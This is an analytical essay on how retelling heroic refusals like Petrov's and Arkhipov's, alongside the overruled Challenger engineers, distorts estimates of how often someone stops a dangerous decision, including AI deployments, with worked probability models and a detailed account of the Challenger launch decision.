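# Overruled dissenters and heroic refusals: what the full record says about whether someone will stop a dangerous AI deployment

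## Two kinds of story about people who said no

Armies, space agencies and companies sometimes make decisions that could kill a great many people, and sometimes a person involved objects. Historians, psychologists and accident investigators have studied such objections for decades. Writers on artificial intelligence are now interested in them too, because a handful of companies decide whether to deploy (release or put to work) AI systems that some of their own staff consider dangerous. A dissenter is a person involved in or close to a decision who objects to it, warns against it or refuses to carry it out. The two best-known dissenters of the nuclear age, the Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, are both reputed to have saved the world.

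Petrov was on duty one night in September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow where computers searched satellite data for signs of an American missile launch. A siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "launch" in red. The system rated the warning as highly reliable and then reported more missiles, five in all. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and that neither telescope nor radar confirmed these. He was not certain, but he called his commanders and told them the warning was a mistake. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. In the usual telling, the Soviet Union would have retaliated if he had passed the warning on as genuine.

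Arkhipov's story took place on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American warships enforcing a blockade of Cuba had found B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine carrying one nuclear torpedo, and were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. Its batteries were almost flat, the temperature in the compartments had reached 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, thought that war might already have begun, and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. In the familiar version, told in National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*, firing required the consent of three senior officers. Savitsky and one other officer were in favour, but Arkhipov refused. The article concludes that the world was very lucky that someone calm enough "was there to say no".

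### What historians dispute

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, does not think Petrov's phone call prevented a nuclear war. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. He argues that a launch alert went automatically to the higher command centres, whatever Petrov did, and that officers there had procedures for checking it because mistaken alerts were fairly common. If they had all believed this one, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only enabled the system to transmit a launch order. It would have given the order itself only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

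The popular version depends on a different Soviet doctrine, one of firing on warning alone. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes a similar assumption, that an incoming attack likely called for immediate retaliation. So the disagreement is mostly about doctrine, and Podvig's account of it is more detailed and probably better. Some doubt remains because nobody knows how leaders who already feared an American first strike would have reacted to a confirmed warning. Podvig himself credits Petrov with "courage and guts" for contradicting a computer system that the Soviets were fiercely proud of.

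Some retellings also embellish the aftermath. National Review's *Stanislav Petrov Saved the World from Destruction* (2018) says the Kremlin demoted and exiled Petrov for breaking his orders, but BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* reports that the official reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook.

The B-59 record is messier because the witnesses disagree about where and when the crisis came. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who commanded the signals intelligence group on board, places it underwater. He remembers Savitsky summoning the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and shouting that they would sink them all. Then Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath", consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't describe a vote or a lone veto.

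Another version puts the worst moment later, on the surface. The National Security Archive (2022), a research organisation in Washington that publishes declassified documents, got this account from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade. B-59 had come up at night to charge its batteries when American aircraft flew over at mast height with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky, blinded, called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still up on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called the captain back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was not there, and Arkhipov, who was, left out his own part in his only known public account, a talk in Moscow in 1997. He said only that after a couple of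 minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft was firing past the boat.

Peace News, which had once printed the simple version, returned to the story after the historian Serhii Plokhy drew on the memories of two more of the crew. It now suggests that the accounts may be compatible. Savitsky would have called for the torpedo twice, once submerged and once on the surface, and changed his mind both times. On balance, Arkhipov probably did talk him down, since he has a part in every version but his own. But he was the brigade's chief of staff and at least the captain's equal, and in the surface version he had a fact to point to and a blocked stairway helped him. The procedure was lucky too, since the other three submarines needed the approval of only two officers to fire, according to the history magazine The Past.

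### Petrov Day, and two uses of a hero

Much of Petrov's fame among people who worry about AI goes back to a blog post, *9/26 is Petrov Day* (Yudkowsky, 2007). In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risk of catastrophe from AI, proposed that readers remember Petrov every 26 September and take a minute not to destroy the world. The post is now on LessWrong, a forum where many people with the same worry meet.

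Since 2014 some of them have marked the day with a small ceremony. LessWrong's *Petrov Day* gives the full script. Participants read aloud by candlelight, lighting one candle for fire, another for language, and so on up to computers. During the passages on B-59 and Serpukhov-15, someone holds a flame close to a pile of paper that stands for human history. The readings then move on to AI. James Babcock, who wrote the script, concludes that AI might turn out safe but that nuclear weapons show this is not certain, since humanity could have wiped itself out without people like Arkhipov and Petrov. In most years since 2019, LessWrong has also run a game in which users can take down the site's front page for a day but ideally leave it up. A member posted a new version of the ceremony booklet in September 2026.

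Nearly all of this honours a virtue, and a virtue can deserve honour even if it is rare, so for that purpose it hardly matters how many other officers would have done what Petrov did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting under Yudkowsky's post, suspected that people pay too little attention to acts like Petrov's because nobody in the environment where humans evolved ever prevented millions of deaths by not pressing a button.

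In the discussion *If you will not honor literally saving the world*, one participant found it troubling to celebrate Petrov for defecting against his own side "merely because in this case, the outcome happened to be good". Chatham House, a policy institute in London, raises the possibility that Petrov did not know how ambiguous his evidence was. No holiday would honour an officer who was equally sure of himself on a night when the missiles were real. Choosing cases to study by how they ended is called selection on the outcome, and it hides how often the same behaviour ended differently.

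The stories do more damage when people use them to estimate how likely a refusal is, and it is easy to move from honouring to estimating. Fjærtoft (2013), in *When personal courage saved the world*, takes up the psychologist Philip Zimbardo's view that individual courage is the only antidote to group pressure. He admits that this sounds implausible to anyone who has worked in a hierarchy, but answers that Petrov's example shows it "can work". One case does prove that it is possible. He then asks why citizens of democracies should not show the courage that two officers showed under a dictatorship. He means this as encouragement, but a reader could easily take it as a forecast.

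A Brookings commentary comes closer to an estimate. It takes three Cold War episodes: President Kennedy's choice of a blockade over air strikes in 1962, Petrov's decision, and American general Leonard Perroots's advice against a matching alert when Soviet forces readied nuclear weapons during a NATO exercise in 1983. It argues that in each case human judgment was better than the doctrine of the day, and that an AI system trained on that doctrine might have started a war. It adds that assuming human restraint every time would be imprudent. That caution is needed because the three episodes were selected from crises that ended without a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also cites Petrov as a case of the human control that kept nuclear war from happening, and asks whether military AI could permit disobedience like his. That is a fair question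 about machines, but it leaves open how often a person in Petrov's position would disobey.

Petrov did not think his decision was typical of what officers do. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, that his colleagues "were taught to give and obey orders", and that anyone else on shift would have passed the alarm up the chain of command.

### Eight ways it can go

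On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching Challenger in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

"Overruled" here means that the objection reached someone with authority, who went ahead anyway. The engineers were as much dissenters as Arkhipov, but the person in charge responded differently. To learn about the odds from either story, we have to compare both with all the other ways such a moment can go. The danger is either real or not, and in either case people respond in one of four ways.

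| | Nobody saw it | Someone saw it and kept silent | Someone objected, and authority went ahead | Someone objected and prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | Disaster or lucky escape, with no warning on record | A silent doubter, who comes to light, if ever, in an inquiry | The Challenger engineers | Arkhipov; Petrov in the popular version |
| **The danger was not real** | An ordinary working day | A private worry that came to nothing | A false alarm, and no harm follows | A false alarm that stops something harmless |

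A silent doubter is a person who saw the danger but did not object. A false alarm is a person's warning about an action that did no harm or would have done none. The satellite error of 1983 was a machine's mistake, so it belongs to a different category. A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. It can fall anywhere in the top row, since luck sometimes prevents a disaster when no dissenter does. A near miss is a vindicated refusal if a refusal prevented the disaster and people later judged that the action would have been disastrous. Arkhipov's intervention probably qualifies, but Petrov's does only if Podvig is wrong about the doctrine.

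Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. It can appear in both kinds of story, and an overruled dissenter may turn to it as a second attempt.

The best-known cases are mostly in the two right-hand cells of the top row. After a disaster, investigators find the memo and question the engineer who wrote it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was, then makes the warning look clearer than it did on the day. An objection that a manager overruled without consequences leaves much less evidence, even if the danger was real and the crew was just lucky. Cases in the bottom row also get little attention. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post illustrated this by noting that about a million cars in Paris had not burned that day and asking which cars made the headlines.

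Successful refusals also go unreported. Petrov kept silent for ten years, and the Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost forty. Other refusals that proved right may well be unnoticed in archives or have been known only to people who have since died, so the famous cases don't necessarily make intervention look more common than it is.

The grid gives two rates that people often confuse. The stop rate is the share of all dangerous decisions that someone halts in time, which is the last cell of the top row divided by the total for that row. The success rate of objections is the share of voiced objections that halt the action, which is the total for the last column divided by the total for the last two columns. An organisation where many people have doubts but don't voice them could have a high success rate of objections and a very low stop rate.

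### The claim about AI

The case against the hero stories depends on three claims, any of which could be false: the famous refusals are unrepresentative of dangerous decisions in general, hearing about them raises people's expectation that someone will refuse, and this expectation misleads them about AI.

Finding out whether the cases are unrepresentative requires examining ordinary, forgotten decisions. Whether the cases lead people to expect that someone will step in is a psychological question, and Petrov Day gives some reason to doubt that they do. People who hold a flame over a heap of paper and hear how close nuclear war came may go home less confident that someone will step in next time.

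Keeping Savitsky's torpedo in its tube was enough to stop it from doing harm, but an AI company that holds back a dangerous system leaves its competitors free to release theirs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledge that no lab can risk slowing down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". A dissenter at one of these companies could therefore object, prevail, and still see another company release a similar system. Expectations can also be too low. An engineer who knows only the Challenger story may underestimate the chance of being heard and say nothing.

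## How selective retelling distorts the estimate

To stop a dangerous decision, a dissenter must notice the danger, object, and prevail. Let *a* be the probability that someone involved notices the danger, *b* the probability that a person who has noticed it objects, and *c* the probability that an objection prevails. The stop rate is then *a* × *b* × *c*, while the success rate of objections is *c* alone.

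Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous decisions, with *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.3, values made up to show the arithmetic. In 500, nobody notices anything wrong. In another 300, someone notices but keeps silent. In the remaining 200, someone objects, and the people in charge overrule 140 of the objections and accept 60. So 30% of objections succeed, but the stop rate is only 6%.

Even if every manager gave way to every objection, the stop rate would rise only to 20%, because nobody objects to 800 of the decisions. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, uses the same kind of chain. A candidate drug leaves usable evidence only if it passes every stage of testing and someone then reports the result. An early stage that few candidates pass can therefore determine most of what researchers see, however easy the later stages are to pass.

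The three probabilities depend on each other. People who expect to be overruled often don't object, so the objections people voice are probably the ones more likely to succeed, and *c* might well fall if the 300 silent doubters spoke up. The product still gives the right stop rate for the decisions as they happened, but it doesn't reliably predict what would happen if one factor changed. It also covers only one decision-maker at a time, so a case where several AI developers face the same choice needs a different calculation.

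### Which objections become stories

Nobody hears about all 200 objections. Let *r₁* be the share of stops that become well-known stories, and *r₂* the share of overruled warnings that do. People who know only the stories will see an apparent success rate of

*r₁c* / (*r₁c* + *r₂*(1 − *c*)).

Suppose that people retell half of the stops but only a tenth of the overruled warnings, because they love a vindicated refusal. The audience then hears about 30 stops and 14 overruled warnings, so it looks as if 68% of warnings led to a stop, more than double the true 30%. A listener who treats 68% as the stop rate for all decisions also ignores those where nobody noticed or nobody spoke, which makes the estimate about eleven times too high.

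The retelling rates could just as easily be reversed. People usually don't hear about it when an engineer quietly talks a manager out of something, whereas a disaster leads to an inquiry. If one in a hundred stops and half of the overruled warnings become known, the apparent success rate falls below 1%.

| Retelling rates | Stops that people hear about | Overruled warnings that people hear about | Apparent success rate (true rate 30%) |
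|---|---|---|---|
| *r₁* = 0.1, *r₂* = 0.1 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| *r₁* = 0.5, *r₂* = 0.1 | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| *r₁* = 0.01, *r₂* = 0.5 | 0.6 | 70 | under 1% |
| *r₁* = 0.5, *r₂* = 0 | 30 | 0 | 100% |

Retelling multiplies the odds of success by *r₁*/*r₂*, so only the ratio of the two rates matters. A ratio of five turns true odds of 3 to 7 (30%) into apparent odds of 15 to 7 (68%). If the rates are equal, the odds don't change, even if both rates are tiny. An audience that sees 68% without knowing the ratio learns very little about the true success rate, which would be 30% if the ratio were five and 99% if it were one to fifty.

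The direction of the bias is therefore an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields. In business, mostly the failures disappear. Marina Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, describes how the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell came to study what he calls the "undersampling of failure". At a seminar on people who had founded several companies, the speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support from sceptics. Denrell thought that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. Firms that fail close down or change course, and managers who fail lose their jobs, so few are left to study. Denrell also thinks that more data would not be enough, because people call the same decision visionary or reckless depending on how it turned out.

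In safety work, stops may be the harder cases to find. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that public incident databases favour highly visible events, and that fields differ in how well they log failures that someone caught in time. Aviation has a mature confidential reporting system, while healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised ones. The paper covers failures of automated systems, so it bears only indirectly on human objections, but an organisation that keeps no record of the failures it caught will probably have a low *r₁* for objections too.

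### When failure leaves no one to tell the story

When *r₂* is zero, as in the last row of the table, the apparent success rate is 100% for any true rate above zero. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025), an experiment on how people use analogies, includes a story that illustrates this. Sailors who had survived shipwrecks in the 18th and 19th centuries often reported that dolphins had nudged them towards an island. Marine biologists later found that dolphins do nudge swimmers playfully, but in all directions. The sailors they pushed out to sea did not return to report it.

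Some people think nuclear history has the same defect. The forum post *we live in the luckiest timeline* argues that anyone alive today was bound to find escapes from catastrophe in the past, such as Petrov's decision, so survival gives "basically zero insight" into the probability of such catastrophes.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) formalizes this kind of distortion for natural disasters. Suppose a catastrophe happens with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still contain people, the share in which the catastrophe happened is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). With *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, that share is 1 in 11, so survivors would estimate the risk at about 9% when it was really 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. The paper concludes that for events that would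 certainly kill everyone, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this gets the inference backwards, and he is probably right. The figure of 1 in 11 is how often survivors will find a catastrophe in their past if its probability is one half. Someone estimating a risk has to do the reverse and work out the probability from the record. Survival is part of that record, and it is evidence of a low risk, because a high one would probably have killed everybody by now. Thomas shows that in a long enough record this evidence cancels out the survivors' undercount of catastrophes, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the risk.

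Thomas illustrates this with a man who flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, and whose dog sometimes barks when it sees heads. The dog doesn't bark. The man has already counted the heads, so the dog's silence adds nothing, though it might suggest few heads to someone who hadn't counted. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies volcanic eruptions on Earth. The Martian could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out humanity and a human could not, but they have the same geological record, and Thomas sees no reason for them to draw different conclusions from it. He expects some philosophers to resist his view that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on how many observers exist.

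Thomas gives an example of real survivorship bias. A researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians however unhealthy it was. If he had picked ten young people at random and all ten had lived to 100, that would be good evidence. The sailors are like the centenarians, because some were always going to survive and tell their story. If Thomas is right, a world that has survived decades of nuclear crises is more like the ten young people.

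The blogger Dynomight argues in *datasets that change the odds you exist* that 62 years without a nuclear war should modestly lower estimates of the yearly risk. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of going 62 years without a war would be about 1 in 700, so the record almost rules that out. At 1% a year the chance would be 54%, so the record hardly counts against it. Dynomight compares treating the record as proof of safety to juggling chainsaws for a few months without an accident and announcing that juggling them is perfectly safe. A participant in the forum discussion *nuclear war anthropics* adds that a nuclear war could leave many survivors, in which case *r₂* would be small but not zero.

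Even a strong record of survival would be evidence only that crises seldom end in war. The reason could be brave officers, the cautious launch procedures that Podvig describes, or luck.

Benoît Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, notes that political and military leaders have long admitted the role of luck while scholars have left it out of their accounts. He also proposes a definition of nuclear luck. In an interview with CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, he describes testing the claim that perfect control explains why no unwanted nuclear explosion has happened. He separates cases where control was enough from those that required something else, and counts all of the latter as luck.

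On this division, the B-59 crisis looks like luck, because the outcome depended on a blocked stairway and the right officer being on the conning tower. How to classify Petrov's night depends on who is right about Soviet doctrine. Control worked if officers higher up would have caught the error, but if Petrov was the only safeguard, control had already failed and the world was lucky that he was on shift. An earlier article by Pelopidas, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, warns that overconfidence in the controllability of nuclear weapons is dangerous. Hero stories could encourage similar overconfidence if people come to see a lucky rescue as a dependable last safeguard.

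### Adding the people who were overruled

Adding the 140 overruled dissenters to the 60 who prevailed would give the correct value of *c*, 30%, but not the stop rate. The stop rate must also count the 500 decisions where nobody noticed the danger and the 300 where nobody spoke. Only 60 of all 1,000 decisions were stopped, or 6%, so using 30% as the stop rate would give an estimate five times too high.

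In practice nobody can collect all 140 overruled warnings, because most come to light only after something has gone wrong. Suppose one in ten of the 940 decisions that nobody stopped ends in disaster. That makes 94 disasters: 50 that nobody foresaw, 30 where someone had doubts but stayed silent, and 14 where managers overruled a warning. No disaster followed the other 126 overruled warnings. The warnings that come to light are also likely to be better founded than the average overruled warning, because more serious dangers are more likely to end in disaster.

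A thorough inquiry can also uncover silent doubters, which improves the estimate of *b*, but estimates based only on disasters are still wrong. Someone had noticed the danger in 44 of the 94 disasters, or 47%, which is close to the true 50%. Of those 44 people, 14 objected, or 32%, while the true figure is 40%. The estimate of *b* is too low because everyone whose objection worked is missing from the files. For the same reason, the estimate of *c* is zero, however willing managers were to listen.

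### Choosing cases by how they ended

Political scientists ran into this problem when they tried to explain economic growth. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Barbara Geddes, 1990) describes how analysts studied a few fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers' organisations, and many analysts concluded that repressing labour helps a country grow.

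Geddes checked this by scoring developing countries on labour repression, from 1 (free unions and frequent legal strikes) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample that included slow-growing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. Governments in stagnant economies had repressed labour just as often, but researchers had overlooked them.

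The East Asian result came from countries that regional specialists happened to know, not countries picked for their growth. But growth in the region was unusually high, so choosing by region had much the same effect as choosing by outcome. Lists of nuclear close calls have the same defect, even for a historian who studies every case on them, because none of the episodes became a nuclear war. If all the officers in those episodes were calm and sceptical of their instruments, that would not show that calm and scepticism prevent disasters, because the engineers whom managers overruled may have had the same qualities.

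Adding a few cases that ended badly helps less than one might hope. Theda Skocpol's book on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions included some countries that avoided revolution, which Geddes calls "a step in the right direction". But Skocpol had no such comparison for her claim that foreign military pressure sets off revolutionary crises. Geddes tested that claim on Latin American countries that had the social structure Skocpol thought necessary, looking for revolutions within twenty years of a serious military defeat. She found seven defeats without a revolution, two revolutions without a defeat, and only one case that fitted the claim, Bolivia.

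She did not think this refuted Skocpol, since her own sample of countries was not random either and her measure of threat was crude. She also did not want scholars to give up case studies, which she considered ideal for finding out in detail how something happens. But case studies cannot test the explanations drawn from them. By that standard, comparing Challenger with Petrov can show how an objection fails or succeeds, but not how often.

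Storytellers also choose cases for a particular feature. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an invented population in which a feature appears in 4 of the 5 successes an author presents, but in only 6 of all 17 successes, and is more common among the failures. In the paper's experiment, hand-picked examples of company founders strongly swayed people's bets. A writer looking for a lone refuser will pass over crises that ended well because a committee was slow to decide or a radio broke. So even among averted disasters, individual refusals may be less common than they seem.

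### What a case-control sample would repair

Selecting on the outcome is legitimate if a researcher does it deliberately and corrects for it. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) recommends the case-control design, which epidemiologists use to study rare diseases. The researcher collects all the cases, or as many as possible, and adds a random sample of controls in which the event did not happen. In the paper's example, a dataset of pairs of countries, year by year since the Second World War, had 303,814 entries, and only 1,042 were at war. Researchers could leave out nearly all of the peaceful entries and still reach much the same conclusions, which in some studies would save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data.

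For the 1,000 dangerous decisions, the cases would be the 94 disasters, and the controls would come from the 906 decisions that ended without one because somebody stopped them or the people involved were lucky. A random sample of one in six of those 906 would contain, on average, 75 decisions where nobody noticed the danger, 45 with a silent doubter, 21 with an overruled warning and 10 stops. Multiplying these counts by six and adding the disasters in each group gives the original totals of 500, 300, 140 and 60. The researcher would have recovered *a*, *b* and *c* by studying 245 decisions instead of 1,000.

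That correction works only if the researcher knows that the sample is one in six. A researcher who doesn't know how many dangerous decisions ended quietly could still compare disasters with controls, but couldn't calculate a stop rate. Somebody would also have to judge which of the quiet decisions had been dangerous without being influenced by the harmless outcome. This is hardest for the 450 in which nobody noticed anything and nothing went wrong.

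King and Zeng also warn against comparing liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients differ from the others in having cancer, but also in having sought medical care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests. Studies of disasters have the same problem, because investigators search the files and interview everyone after a disaster, while nobody searches the files of a decision that turned out fine. Warnings would then seem more common before disasters even if they were just as common before other decisions. King and Zeng suggest, among other remedies, drawing the controls from people who took the same cancer test and turned out to be healthy. The equivalent for dangerous decisions would be to count only the objections that an organisation recorded before anyone knew how the decision would end.

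## The Challenger launch decision

The Challenger case has an unusually full record. Engineers put their warnings in memos months and even years before the accident. Afterwards, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) collected those memos and questioned the people behind the launch decision. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, also wrote his own account.

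The dispute was about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's two booster rockets. Each rocket was a stack of steel segments, and each joint between segments had two O-rings, one behind the other, to keep burning gas from escaping. In the first fraction of a second after ignition, pressure inside the rocket bent the joints slightly open, and the O-rings had to spring outwards quickly enough to fill the gap. Cold rubber is harder and responds more slowly. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The second ring was a backup, but it might not seal either once the joint had opened far enough.

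### Eight years of warnings

The first objections came from inside NASA, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. In a 1977 pressure test the joint opened, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. He then drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed. In the first, signed in January 1978, they warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". In the second, signed in January 1979, they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol apparently never received the memos and did not expect the opening to cause serious trouble, and NASA kept the design.

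Shuttles began flying in April 1981, and on the second flight hot gas burned into an O-ring. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. In December 1982 Marshall stopped listing the second ring as a dependable backup, which meant the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver. Managers calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. They justified further flights with a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches still held pressure, a margin of about 5%.

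In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments and left jet-black soot in the grease behind it. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring recovers its shape. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

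In June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its first ring had never sealed and that gas had eroded the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold meant to last until someone solved the problem or showed why it would not occur on the next flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

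Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, on 31 July 1985. *Supporting Materials*, part of an online teaching case about the disaster, reproduces the memo. He wrote that if the nozzle failure recurred in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and people could die. He asked for a full-time team. Lund announced a task force in August, but in October Bob Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but when the Commission asked whether he had voiced that concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

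In the memos from these years that the Commission quotes, people asked for a redesign, more tests, thicker shims or more staff, but no one asked NASA to stop flying. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers presented the history of O-ring damage to NASA headquarters and concluded that it was safe to continue. In December Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project and would oppose the launch seven weeks later, asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who had prepared the request, told the Commission that he had done so because Marshall had asked.

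### The evening of 27 January

NASA called off a launch attempt on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). A Marshall manager asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern. By the first telephone conference, at 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol favoured waiting until noon or the afternoon. A larger conference began at about 8:45 p.m., linking Thiokol's plant in Utah with Marshall and with the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

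Lund presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the booster programme, supported it. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later explained that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. April was an exaggeration, since three earlier launches in January and February had met the 53°F limit.

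At that moment the dissenters had won. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* (February 1986) reported that NASA's policy was to postpone a launch if the contractor refused to recommend it. But Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to reconsider, and the break lasted half an hour.

In *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Boisjoly recalls that as soon as someone pressed the mute button, Thiokol's general manager, Jerry Mason, said softly that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly put photographs of the soot on the table and told the managers not to ignore what the photographs showed. Both men stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.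 Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote.

The executives, Mason and Lund, remembered a calm discussion of the facts that ended in a judgment call. Mason said that during the break they raised a point they had not made clearly before, that a ring had still sealed in a test with 0.125 inches cut out of it. But Lund also gave an explanation that supports Boisjoly's. He testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they could not.

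Money may also have influenced the decision. *40 years after Challenger* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and that its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year. Mulloy denied applying pressure, and Mason said that Marshall's comments had made little difference to him. But the Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

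At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line had anything to add, and nobody did. Boisjoly was so upset that he later could not remember the question. He also told the Commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide, so he saw no point in going further.

McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F, and he asked how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below that range. He said that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. He also argued for waiting because of ice on the launch pad and rough seas that were driving the booster recovery ships back towards shore. The NASA managers told him that these issues were not his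 concern and that they would pass them on as advice.

Accounts of McDonald's refusal to sign differ. The Los Angeles Times reported that he usually signed the launch consent form but refused this time, and that Kilminster signed instead. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that Kilminster signed all such documents. Either way, the refusal did not stop the launch, because NASA needed only one signature from Thiokol. McDonald had no veto, unlike Arkhipov in the familiar version of the B-59 story.

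### Who objected and who never heard

| Person | What they did on 27 and 28 January | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and Thompson (Thiokol) | Argued against launching on the call and again during the break | Thiokol's executives; Marshall's managers heard only the first round |
| Lund and Kilminster (Thiokol) | Recommended against launching, then reversed | Marshall's managers |
| McDonald (Thiokol) | Argued for delay during the break and after the call | Mulloy and Reinartz |
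| Judson Lovingood (Marshall) | Advised warning the shuttle programme manager | Reinartz |
| Managers from Rockwell, which built the orbiter | Said that they could not assure safety because of ice | The shuttle programme manager |

Most of the people at Thiokol who saw the danger seem to have left the arguing to two colleagues, Boisjoly and Thompson. A Thiokol official told the Los Angeles Times that 15 engineers remained opposed after the executives had voted. But Boisjoly testified that only he and Thompson had kept arguing vigorously during the break, in a room with about ten engineers. According to *Supporting Materials*, Jack Kapp, the manager who had countersigned Boisjoly's July memo, said nothing that night, and Ebeling did not confront the executives, although Russell remembers Ebeling as one of four engineers who insisted that launching was too risky.

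Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, were above Mulloy and Reinartz in the launch chain. Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, had suggested telling Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings, because he thought managers at his level had resolved the matter. Early the next morning he told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then recommended launching. Lucas was not in the launch chain and did not pass this on.

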